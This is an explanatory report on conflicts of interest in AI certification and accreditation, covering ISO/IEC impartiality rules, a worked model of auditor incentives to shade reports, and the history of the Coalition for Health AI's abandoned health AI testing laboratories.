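# Conflicts of interest in industry-led AI assurance and accreditation

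## How standards, certification and accreditation work, and where interests conflict

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Who will choose those auditors, pay them and check their work is now a practical question.

Assurance is any process in which someone examines a product or an organization and reports to others whether it meets stated requirements. Financial audits and crash tests are examples. The report is useful only if outsiders can believe it, and they have less reason to when the examiner has a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest exists when an examiner, or a person who writes the rules, stands to gain or lose from a judgment that others trust them to make impartially. It is not misconduct, and many people who have one report honestly,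 but outsiders usually cannot tell which people do.

In AI, the companies that build or deploy systems often help to write the standards and fund or choose the testers, and they sometimes sit on the testers' boards. Such overlaps arose around the testing laboratories that the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, planned and then abandoned. Other industries have a much longer record with similar arrangements, going back decades.

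### From standard to certificate

A standard is a published document that sets out requirements or methods for common use. Two international bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), publish many of the best-known standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, lists requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, duties and internal checks an organization uses to run its AI work. A company may want to show its customers that it meets this standard.

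ISO develops standards but, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*, neither certifies anyone nor accredits those who do. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, or certifier, which audits it against the relevant standard and issues a certificate if the evidence is good enough. ISO describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements.

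Accreditation bodies, or accreditors, check the certifiers. Accreditation is their formal finding that an examining body is itself competent and impartial. (Hospitals also use "accreditation" for their own certification, which causes some confusion.) India's accreditor is the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), and its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) shows how the check begins. The long form goes through the rules for certifiers clause by clause. Beside each clause, the certifier writes where its own manuals address it, and NABCB's assessors then enter a yes or a no, with comments.

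National accreditors in turn review one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Since 1 January 2026 they have done this under Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced two older organizations and runs an arrangement for recognizing accredited results across borders. No higher body necessarily reviews the accreditors. ISO's vocabulary for the field, *Conformity assessment* (2020), allows an accreditor's authority to come from government, but also from contracts or market acceptance.

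Customers, regulators, insurers and the public see the certificate but not the audit behind it, and they can easily read too much into it. Auditors look at samples, so an audit cannot guarantee full conformity, as the American accreditor IAS cautions in its slides *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016). A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how a company manages its AI, not whether any particular model is safe. The company pays the certifier, the certifier usually pays the accreditor, and the user generally pays neither.

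The field classifies examinations by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, an organization examines itself or its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in the result. Examples include a consumer group, a regulator enforcing consumer protection law, or a purchaser inspecting a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest. ISO bases the distinction on control, so an internal audit that an outside consultant carries out on a company's behalf and under its control is still first-party. Investors in a product also count as first parties.

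In AI, people apply the label "third-party" to a wide range of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information. Much of this work probably still deserves the label, since influence is not the same as control. But if a contract let the developer decide what the testers looked at and whether anyone else saw the results, the work would be close to a first-party assessment, however good the testers were.

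### The impartiality rules

ISO and IEC maintain a family of standards, numbered from 17000, for the bodies that test and certify. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, including those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for that work because, according to ISO, auditors of AI need specialised knowledge and clear rules.

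All of these depend on impartiality. *Impartiality*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduces the definition for laboratories as objectivity, meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or have been resolved so that they do not adversely influence the laboratory's work. The rules therefore tolerate conflicts, provided that someone manages them. The laboratory standard also drops the word "independence" from a list of near-synonyms for impartiality taken from ISO/IEC 17021-1, probably because a laboratory inside a factory that tests the factory's own goods cannot be independent of the factory but can still qualify as impartial under the standard.

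The committee behind ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO (2015) published in June 2015, sorted the dangers into four threats, and defined them in its 2014 draft:

- Self-interest: the examiner acts for its own benefit, above all its financial benefit.
- Self-review: the examiner judges its own work, as when a certifier audits a management system on which it earlier gave advice.
- Familiarity: the examiner knows or trusts the other side too well to go looking for evidence.
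- Intimidation: the examiner feels coerced, openly or secretly, for instance by the prospect of losing the job to a replacement.

Intimidation can include ordinary commercial pressure. A client can intimidate a certifier without making a threat if both know that several other certifiers would like the contract. Auditor shopping, in which a company picks the examiner it expects to give the most favourable result, can therefore affect even examiners who never lose a client to it.

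In the same draft, the committee acknowledged that certifiers depend on fees from the clients they certify, and called this a potential threat to impartiality. IAS, summarizing the final text, says more directly that a client paying for certification is a threat. But this acknowledgement is one of the standard's principles, which are not requirements, so an accreditor cannot fail a certifier for taking its client's money. It can only hold the certifier to a later clause that requires it to evaluate its finances and sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

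The rules on self-review are much firmer. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not offer management-system consultancy or carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. If it has done a client's internal audits, the recognized remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that client's system. A two-year gap is also the remedy when a client took advice from a body related to the certifier, or when a member of the certifier's staff personally advised the client. A required gap before someone may move between examining a company and working for it is called a cooling-off period. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban. According to NABCB, which lists the additions in full, certifiers may not consult on AI, information security, data protection or risk management for ISO/IEC 42001 clients, or evade the bar on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. A certifier may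 still lecture on public courses if the content is generic, and may visit a client before the audit to settle its scope and judge whether the client is ready.

Product certifiers work under a similar ban. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), a form from an international scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 17065. Neither the certifier nor any company it controls may design, make, install, distribute or maintain the product it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients. However, European Accreditation's *Management of CB’s impartiality* (2024), a published answer from the association of Europe's accreditors, states that a certifier may advise a client in fields it does not certify, because "consultancy" in the standard means taking part in the design, manufacture or upkeep of the thing being certified. A certifier could therefore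 in principle earn more from advising a client than from certifying it, subject only to the general duty to resist financial pressure. The ban addresses self-review but does not reduce self-interest, and may increase it.

ISO/IEC 17065 does have one safeguard against commercial pressure in general. Each certifier must have a "mechanism" for safeguarding impartiality, which can be a committee of clients, users, regulators and consumer groups. No single interest may predominate, and the certifier's own staff count as a single interest. If management disregards the committee's input, the committee may act independently, for example by informing the accreditor or public authorities. The certifier must also tell anyone who asks how it is funded and, in general terms, what it charges. These provisions are useful, but the certifier itself identifies and invites the interested parties.

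The impartiality clause of ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to identify risks to their impartiality on an ongoing basis and to be able to demonstrate how they eliminate or minimize each one. It does not list banned activities. How strict the requirement is in practice depends on the accreditor. Italy's accreditor, ACCREDIA (2022), has published rulings on specific conflicts. It accepts a laboratory that earns a significant part of its revenue from a few customers if the laboratory manages the conflict with a risk analysis. On much the same condition, it accepts a laboratory whose main client holds a large block of its shares, and a manufacturer's in-house laboratory, even one that also tests for other firms.

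Several of ACCREDIA's outright refusals concern paperwork. It rejects management that has made no formal commitment to impartiality, and laboratories that change their corporate structure without updating their risk analysis. Its rulings are stricter in regulated sectors. For example, in-house laboratories do not qualify for work under the European Union's construction products rules.

A risk analysis has some value because the laboratory must record the conflict, and an assessor can then ask about it. But the analysis doesn't change the big customer's share of revenue or the laboratory's incentive to keep that customer happy.

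### Why the companies are involved at all

Hardly any field keeps the examined companies out of the process altogether, even though that would be simpler. The companies are involved because they have the expertise, the data and the money.

In a young technical field, many of the people who know how a system is likely to fail work for the firms that build it, or did until recently. Few others have this knowledge, and some of them have interests of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, from UL Solutions, a safety-testing company, and from the AI Underwriting Company. Some of these organizations could gain work if governments and developers followed the paper's advice. The paper lists affiliations on its first page and includes a note that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement, and it is hard to see how anyone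 could have written a competent proposal without such people. This is still a mild conflict of interest, and it would be much more serious if the paper set binding rules.

Auditors' dependence on companies is harder to avoid for data than for expertise. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and conduct against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. This information includes model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Much of it is legitimately confidential, and publishing details of a company's defences could help attackers. Unless a law compels access, the company decides who gets it. The company can also narrow or delay access, which gives it some influence even over an auditor who takes none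 of its money.

Anyone can rely on a public certificate for free, so no single user has much reason to pay for the audit. Governments could pay, but Brundage and colleagues would rather not rely entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity and speed that the work needs. The company being audited wants the certificate and can afford it, so in most fields it chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the client-pays model. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

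### When shading a report pays

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how the client-pays model can tempt an examiner to make a report more favourable than the evidence allows.

Suppose an examiner has found something bad. Let F be the future fees at stake with this client, and q the chance that an honest bad report loses the client. Let p be the chance that a shaded report comes to light, and L what the examiner loses if it does, through fines, lawsuits, the departure of other clients or the loss of its accreditation. After an honest report the examiner can expect future fees of (1 − q) × F. A shaded report keeps the client, and so the whole of F, but brings an expected loss of p × L. Shading pays when F − p × L is greater than (1 − q) × F, which simplifies to

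q × F > p × L

If q = 0.6, F = $1 million, p = 0.05 and L = $10 million, the left side is $600,000 and the right side is $500,000, so shading the report is more profitable by $100,000. If q falls to 0.3 and the other values stay the same, the left side drops to $300,000 and the honest report is more profitable. The two sides are equal at q = 0.5. With q back at 0.6, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to a little over 6% also makes the honest report more profitable.

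The formula overstates the deterrent because it treats each report separately. Suppose L is the loss from a ruined reputation, which the examiner can suffer only once, and the examiner shades reports for ten such clients. If each report has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 40%, for an expected loss of roughly $4 million. The ten clients' fees are worth $6 million. Shading all ten reports is more profitable than ten separate calculations would suggest, because each additional report adds less to the expected loss when earlier ones may already have ruined the examiner's reputation.

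Different remedies change different terms of the formula. Having someone other than the client appoint the examiner lowers q, limiting how much an examiner may earn from one client lowers F, inspections raise p, and penalties raise L. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers of AI management systems to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This makes it more likely that people harmed by a negligent certification can collect compensation. But it also lowers L, which counts only the examiner's own losses, unless the insurer raises the premium for careless work.

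Frontier AI looks like a difficult case on this test. There are few possible clients, so F is likely to be large relative to an auditor's income. And p may well be small, because most of the evidence that would expose a slanted report is confidential.

The argument so far assumes that the examiner knows the report is slanted. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that the main problem in auditing is unconscious bias rather than corruption. People who want a conclusion to be true accept evidence for it too readily and discount evidence against it, without noticing. Auditing is open to this bias because so much of it depends on judgment. An AI auditor might have to decide, for instance, whether a safeguard that fails in a few tests out of a hundred is adequate, and an honest person could answer either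 way.

If they are right, penalties and inspections will do less than the formula implies. An auditor who sincerely believes the favourable reading does not think the report is shaded, and so has no reason to fear p or L. Changing who appoints and pays the auditor is more likely to work, because it removes the reason for wanting a favourable answer, even a reason the auditor was unaware of.

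## The Coalition for Health AI and its abandoned testing laboratories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes some of the AI tools that hospitals in the United States use, but many, including some that large hospitals build themselves, don't need its approval and have not been reviewed by any regulator. To find out whether a product will work on its own patients, a hospital has to test it, which small hospitals can rarely afford, or trust the seller. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) planned a national network of laboratories to do this testing. It dropped the plan little more than a year after proposing it, and much of the argument over who would run, fund and check the laboratories took place in public.

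### The proposal

CHAI began in 2021 as a volunteer project. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found it while working at MITRE, a nonprofit that advises US government agencies on technology. In December 2023 its leaders set out the laboratory plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that guidance on testing health AI existed but that the country had no public, nationwide way to apply it. They called for a public-private partnership to support laboratories that would use the best available methods and circulate their reports widely.

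The proposal also discussed local, commercial and government-run laboratories, and suggested starting with a few that would try different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' summary of the paper, *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. John Halamka, who co-wrote the proposal and is president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the clinic's digital arm, wrote on his blog in January 2024 that commercial laboratories run by large AI developers were "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons" (*Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, Mayo Clinic Platform).

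In Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, Anderson, by then CHAI's first chief executive, expected about 30 laboratories to be running within the year. Each would hold patient records from its own part of the country, so a hospital with mostly urban Black patients, for example, could look for a laboratory with similar patients to test a product. According to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, the laboratories would measure a model's accuracy, look for bias, compare results across groups of patients, simulate the model's use in a clinic and monitor it once it was in use. CHAI itself would certify the laboratories and, as it promised in *Our goal*, publish report cards on the models in a public registry.

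### Who ran CHAI and who paid for it

CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024. PlainCharity, a directory of tax-exempt organizations, lists it as a "business league", the American tax category for trade associations, rather than as a charity.

The new board had nine members, seven of them with votes. Halamka chaired it, and Michael Pencina of Duke University was secretary and treasurer. Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition for Health AI Names CEO, Directors, Advisory Boards* lists Nigam Shah of Stanford, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, among the other directors. Saria was also founder and president of Bayesian Health, a health AI company. Halamka, Pencina, Shah and Saria, the first four names on the *JAMA* proposal, all sat on the board that would carry it out.

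CHAI (2024) named 24 founding partners. Twenty were nonprofits, mostly hospital systems, including Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Mount Sinai. The other four were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CVS Health, a pharmacy and insurance company.

The public figures do not establish how much the founding health systems paid. The trade news outlet Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement on the subject and reported in *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* (February 2026) that founding systems including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins "pledged $1.25 million". This could mean $1.25 million each or $1.25 million together. PlainCharity gives CHAI's revenue from its tax filing as $2.6 million, so the four systems cannot each have paid $1.25 million, a total of $5 million, within the year of that filing. But they could have each pledged that amount and spread the payments over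 several years.

Some startups shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, one startup told Fierce Healthcare. The terms are not public. Under revenue sharing, CHAI earns more when the startup sells more, so if CHAI also certifies that startup, it has a financial reason to keep doing so. A flat membership fee creates a weaker incentive because it does not rise with the startup's sales.

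The board's two non-voting members were federal officials Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Troy Tazbaz, who ran the FDA's digital health centre. Both also co-wrote the *JAMA* proposal. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, spoke at CHAI's launch and said that overseeing health AI was too large a task for his agency alone.

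The two officials left the board in July 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare, Tripathi said he had just become HHS's chief AI officer and that the job could present conflicts. The FDA said it withdrew Tazbaz because it no longer needed to take part "at that level". Some later accounts say both men resigned over conflicts of interest, but at the time only Tripathi mentioned them.

### The draft rules for laboratories

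In October 2024 CHAI released a draft framework for certifying laboratories. CHAI (2024) based it on ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and wrote it with the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, and "several emerging quality assurance labs", so some of the laboratories to be certified helped to write the rules. The framework also covered the protection of developers' intellectual property and, drawing on FDA guidance, the quality of the patient data.

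In "certifying" laboratories, CHAI would have been acting as an accreditor while depending on money from hospitals that were likely to run laboratories and from companies that developed AI. Ordinary accreditors also depend on fees from the bodies they check, but CHAI's position was worse because its funders might have included both the laboratory running a test and the developer of the AI being tested.

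CHAI described its conflict-of-interest rule in several ways. In its announcement, it promised mandatory disclosure of conflicts between laboratories and model developers. Anderson told Healthcare Dive that CHAI would verify that laboratories had no financial connection with developers. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI wrote that conformity with ISO/IEC 17025 helps ensure that laboratories are "free of any commercial conflicts of interests".

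A disclosure rule would have let a university's laboratory test a product that the university had invested in, provided that it declared the investment. A ban on financial connections would have prohibited the test and, if applied strictly, disqualified many of the institutions that wanted to run laboratories. The claim about the ISO standard was too strong, since a laboratory can comply with the standard and still have a large conflict of interest.

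The draft left auditor shopping unresolved. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*, Anderson predicted that members would want more uniform measurements so that developers could not pick a laboratory for its favourable results. The risk was real because the laboratories were supposed to differ from one another. Suppose, hypothetically, that a mediocre model has a 20% chance of passing at any one laboratory, depending on the patients in that laboratory's records. If the results are independent, a developer who tries five laboratories has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of passing at least once, even if every laboratory is honest.

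A complete public registry would solve much of the problem, because a hospital could see that a product had failed four tests as well as passed one. A registry would not help if developers chose which results to include. At this stage, CHAI planned to make the results public.

### The argument over payment

Later that month about 80 people from CHAI's member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss the draft. Reporters could attend if they did not identify the speakers. The fullest account is Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. Anderson had promised the first two certified laboratories by the end of the year, and roughly 32 organizations had expressed interest in certification, but the members had not yet agreed on who the laboratories' customers would be.

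Participants agreed that a developer who wanted an outside test before FDA review should pay for it. They found it harder to agree on who should pay when a hospital was deciding whether to buy a product. A doctor from a large academic medical centre argued that the hospital should, because hospitals already bear the cost of trying products out and might gladly pay someone to take over the work. Another attendee thought hospitals might pay more to avoid a conflict of interest. Participants worried that a vendor who paid might expect a stamp of approval in return.

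Some members replied that the buyer would pay in the end anyway, because a vendor would add the cost of the test to its price. They were probably right, but the conflict remains because a vendor that hires the laboratory can take its next product to another one. The doctor also suggested splitting the bill between buyer and developer, with the developer's share rising over time, which would have given the buyer some say at first and less later.

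Other problems concerned whether the laboratories could work as businesses. Participants doubted that a laboratory could support itself if it specialized in one kind of product, such as a single type of imaging software. Rural hospitals would benefit most from outside testing but were least able to afford it. One participant guessed that health systems, each working separately, spent hundreds of millions of dollars in total on evaluating AI, but pooling the money would have required them to cooperate with competitors. Hospitals and companies feared for their intellectual property if they worked too closely with a laboratory inside a rival institution. It was also unclear whether Duke, Mayo or Stanford, which a source described to Fierce Healthcare as among the most prolific developers, would send out models they had built for their own patients to be tested.

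### The objections and CHAI's replies

Critics began attacking the plan within days of the March 2024 launch. They often combined complaints that have different answers.

One concern was that institutions that build AI would run the laboratories. Halamka told Reader (2024), a reporter at Politico, that major universities would probably host them. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* listed Duke, Mayo and Stanford as sites. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), pointed out that several of these organizations ran their own AI incubators, whose products could compete directly with those they would review.

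Such a laboratory would have reason to mark down a rival as well as to favour its own side, and it would see confidential details of the rival's product. CHAI's leadership also had a possible conflict. In March 2024, MITRE and UMass Chan Medical School announced an assurance laboratory. Reader's article from the same month identified Anderson as both CHAI's chief executive and MITRE's chief digital health physician. If that laboratory had applied for certification then, CHAI's chief executive would have had a stake in the applicant.

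CHAI replied that Google and Microsoft would not be validating their smaller competitors, and Anderson added that small rural health systems could become laboratories too. The draft also required disclosure. None of this addressed Yoo's main point, about university hospitals. CHAI expected most laboratories to be existing AI companies, health systems and academic medical centres. One attendee in Las Vegas noted that some manufacturing laboratories validate products they also create, under very detailed disclosure rules. This is a precedent, but a health AI laboratory would also have tested other developers' products.

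Startups also worried that established companies and hospitals would set the terms for entering the market. Punit Soni, who runs the health AI company Suki AI, told Reader that working only with tech giants increased the risk of regulatory capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. Testing at CHAI's laboratories would have been voluntary, but if the big hospital systems in CHAI had asked vendors for a report card, a startup without one would have lost a large part of its market. Testing would also have been harder for a small firm to afford than for Microsoft.

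Pencina answered that large technology companies had only one vote in seven on the board. He described the membership as one third academic, one third commercial, and one third nonprofit health systems and advocacy groups. Halamka promised membership dues on a sliding scale, and Anderson invited startups that wanted a say to join. Anderson told the technology site Gizmodo that about 700 of the 3,000 members were startups by October 2025.

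The vote count is accurate, but established firms had more influence than it suggests. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reported to the directors. Several directors came from hospital systems that develop AI, which are also established players.

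Some of the critics also had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, including health care startups, which would have borne the cost of outside testing. Its founders have backed a $100 million effort to influence AI policy. Yoo's criticism of the laboratories probably still deserves to be taken seriously, because Halamka, who had the opposite interest, had made much the same point about laboratories run by AI developers.

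Yoo and the startups would have had the same complaints about a purely private scheme, but Republican members of Congress were more concerned about the government's role. In June 2024 a group of them wrote to the FDA, asking what role it had in CHAI's laboratories and warning it against handing its responsibilities to organizations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. That December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism* (2024), four Republican representatives wrote to HHS, arguing that the laboratories could create conflicts of interest and erode public trust, and asking the department to reconsider its support.

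Two of the officials had helped to write the proposal and had sat on the board, which created a self-review problem. If HHS later had to decide whether to rely on the laboratories' reports, it would be judging a scheme that its own people had helped to design. Pencina replied that both men had obtained the proper government approvals and that CHAI had no interest in pushing a particular regulation. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's medical device centre, told a congressional hearing in May 2024 that the agency might consider anything useful that CHAI produced, but that neither worked for the other.

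In practice, the separation between HHS and CHAI was less clear. In September 2024, HHS deputy secretary Andrea Palm announced that the department would deliver a national network of assurance laboratories. Fierce Healthcare called the announcement mistaken, and Anderson told the outlet that he did not know what it meant. Days before President Trump took office in January 2025, HHS published a strategic plan that cited the *JAMA* proposal and raised the possibility of new rules to encourage public-private validation of AI. The department was still treating the CHAI board's idea as a possible basis for policy six months after the officials had left the board.

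### From laboratories to "assurance resource providers"

No laboratory had been certified by the end of 2024. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the concept had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, after a series of conversations over CHAI's lifetime. He recalled talking with a rich hospital that was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. CHAI's founders had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing products before hospitals bought them, but he said they cared more about monitoring products already in use.

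CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025, and even then Anderson described it as a difference in "naming conventions". At a members' meeting at Stanford on 3 June, he insisted that the laboratories were not dead, in response to a newsletter from the health news site STAT that had reported they were.

A few days earlier CHAI had certified its first "assurance resource provider", a software company called BeeKeeperAI. The plan had changed by then, and this was the nearest CHAI came to a working laboratory. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and the Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied patient data, initially for chronic heart failure. A developer could run its model on the data inside BeeKeeperAI's secure system, which protected both the model and the patient records, and get back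 a measure of its performance.

The developer paid for testing, at a price that depended on how much data it needed, for how long, and how complex the model was. It could also decide whether and when to publish the result in CHAI's registry, although CHAI had earlier promised that results would be public. Because a developer could withhold a bad report, it hardly needed a favourable one. Hospitals could therefore end up seeing mostly good results even if BeeKeeperAI's staff had little reason to bias the results.

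CHAI had certified BeeKeeperAI, a company partly owned by Mount Sinai, one of CHAI's founding partners. Mount Sinai had invested in BeeKeeperAI since its first major funding round. The stake gave Mount Sinai an interest in BeeKeeperAI's fees, and so in keeping developers happy. The conflict would be more serious if BeeKeeperAI ran a test for a developer in which Mount Sinai also had a stake. CHAI required conflict of interest disclosures and agreements as part of certification, in line with the weaker version of its earlier rule.

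BeeKeeperAI also had no customers at the time, and none in the pipeline. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many startups with a supposedly finished model were really at an earlier stage, while others had already begun to sell and another validation "could create waves for them". Hospitals could not use the service to test a product on their own patients, because the providers did not offer local validation.

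In June CHAI announced four more providers: Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. They provided software that helps a hospital manage and monitor the AI it already has, rather than outside testing of products. Signal1, for instance, could generate reports in the format of CHAI's "model card", a standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and known risks. These companies agreed to follow CHAI's standards and built CHAI's products into their software, and CHAI presented them to its members as vetted partners. When the hospital is the customer, the provider has less reason to flatter the developer. But CHAI was recommending vendors to its members, and some of those members were sharing revenue with it. It isn't known whether any of the recommended vendors were also doing so.

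Accounts differ on whether CHAI ever certified two laboratories. In October 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that it had. A second Becker's article, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, said CHAI had "established" two. Fierce Healthcare's history describes the laboratories as an idea that was dropped. The two were most likely BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, software companies that Gizmodo named, also in October 2025, as certified providers of a voluntary test. If so, Becker's was counting testing services as laboratories.

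CHAI therefore certified no laboratory of the kind it had proposed, which was to have public results and regional patient data. It certified at most two testing services, one of which had no customers when it launched, though it certified more than two companies if governance software counts. *Gesund.ai Joins Forces with the Coalition for Health AI* (2025), a press release of 2 October, announced another certified provider, and Signal1 signed its certification agreement the same month.

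### The break with the Trump administration

By then the government had turned against CHAI. On 1 October 2025 Politico reported that HHS did not support it. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, followed with an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate startups, and called this regulatory outsourcing. They objected that Biden appointees sat on CHAI's board while HHS was planning outside audits of health AI developers, and wrote that CHAI was a top candidate for that work. They promised not to spend taxpayers' money on assurance laboratories. On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote on X that CHAI must not be allowed to build a "regulatory cartel".

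The complaint about the officials was fair, though they had left the board 15 months earlier. The claim about regulatory power was wrong, because CHAI had none. Membership and testing were voluntary, and by October 2025 CHAI had dropped its plan for the laboratories. O'Neill made a more careful argument to Politico. He said he had heard from people in the industry that startups felt they had to join, and that nobody should feel compelled to submit work for analysis by competitors or people entangled with them. Yoo had made a similar argument 18 months before.

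Anderson wrote to members that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role". He told Fierce Healthcare that the attack had surprised him because CHAI had met with several HHS agencies that year at the administration's request.

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI in the same period. Fierce Healthcare links their exit to the op-ed, but the timing is less clear. STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported on 10 October that Amazon had not renewed its membership and that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company connected its decision with the administration. Horvitz later gave up his board seat. Anderson said that no hospital or other care provider left and that several joined.

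CHAI then dropped its certificates. In January 2026 its slides still used the headings "Certify" and "Certified Governance". On 11 February a representative of Signal1 told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the provider scheme and had asked the companies to stop calling themselves certified immediately. Signal1 had signed its certification agreement only four months earlier. CHAI said that its community wanted "a whole ecosystem of tools and frameworks" and that the scheme was now a broader Partner Program. It did not say that the certificates had been a mistake. The change removed the most obvious conflict in the scheme, since a partner's logo implies impartial judgment less strongly than a certificate does.

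CHAI has since worked mainly on guidance and on bringing its members together, including in a partnership with the Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor. In July 2026 it launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*). In August it set up a group to write playbooks on defending against the most capable AI models and on using them (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). The laboratories were supposed to supply some of the proof that health AI tools work. Anderson called the need for such proof the industry's biggest obstacle, rather than policy, when he discussed state "sandboxes" on 2 December, in which companies try out health AI under a state's supervision (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state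 AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

### Conflicts of interest or lack of demand

Anderson attributes the collapse to lack of demand. He has a reason to prefer this explanation, because misjudging the market is less embarrassing than creating a design that people did not trust. But some of the evidence for it comes from people with the opposite incentive. Blum was launching a testing service and would have gained from announcing customers, yet he admitted he had none. The members who met in Las Vegas wanted the laboratories to succeed, but they could not agree on who would buy the tests.

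The dates also support Anderson's account. CHAI gave up the laboratories in early 2025, months before the op-ed and before Microsoft and Amazon left, so neither can have caused the decision. The Republican letters and the 2024 election came before it. The election may have reduced demand for testing. Developers had some reason to prepare for outside testing while HHS was considering rules that would reward it, and much less after January 2025. Anderson has not given this as a reason, and he says relations with the new administration were good at the time.

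The damage from conflicts of interest is easier to trace in CHAI's standing with government than in demand for its laboratories. The conflicts gave Congress a reason to object in 2024 and HHS a reason to disown CHAI in 2025, although party politics clearly played a part in both. They probably also reduced demand. A developer that feared for its intellectual property had good reason to avoid a laboratory inside a competing hospital, and a hospital had less reason to pay for a report if the vendor had chosen the laboratory. The number of customers CHAI lost this way is unknown because it never opened a laboratory without those conflicts.

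CHAI's network never produced results, so there is no evidence that any conflicted laboratory slanted them. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller project, an AI Assessment Lab limited to predictive models for cardiovascular and related diseases. If developers use it, CHAI's difficulty probably lay more in the size and design of its network than in a lack of interest in outside testing.

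## Hospital accreditors that now certify AI: the Joint Commission and URAC

While CHAI was giving up its laboratories, two established accreditors moved into health AI. URAC, a nonprofit that accredits pharmacies, insurers and other health companies, opened an AI programme in September 2025. The Joint Commission, CHAI's partner, introduced a certificate for hospitals in June 2026. URAC calls its award an accreditation, but both awards are certifications as this report uses the term.

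Both programmes examine how an organization governs its AI through policies, records, staff training and monitoring. Neither tests whether a model works, so a hospital could hold either award while one of its tools performed badly on its patients.

### The Joint Commission's certificate

The Joint Commission (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would write AI guidance and build a certification programme with CHAI. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, came out that September and has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The two organizations wrote that they did not intend it to "validate the effectiveness of AI tools themselves".

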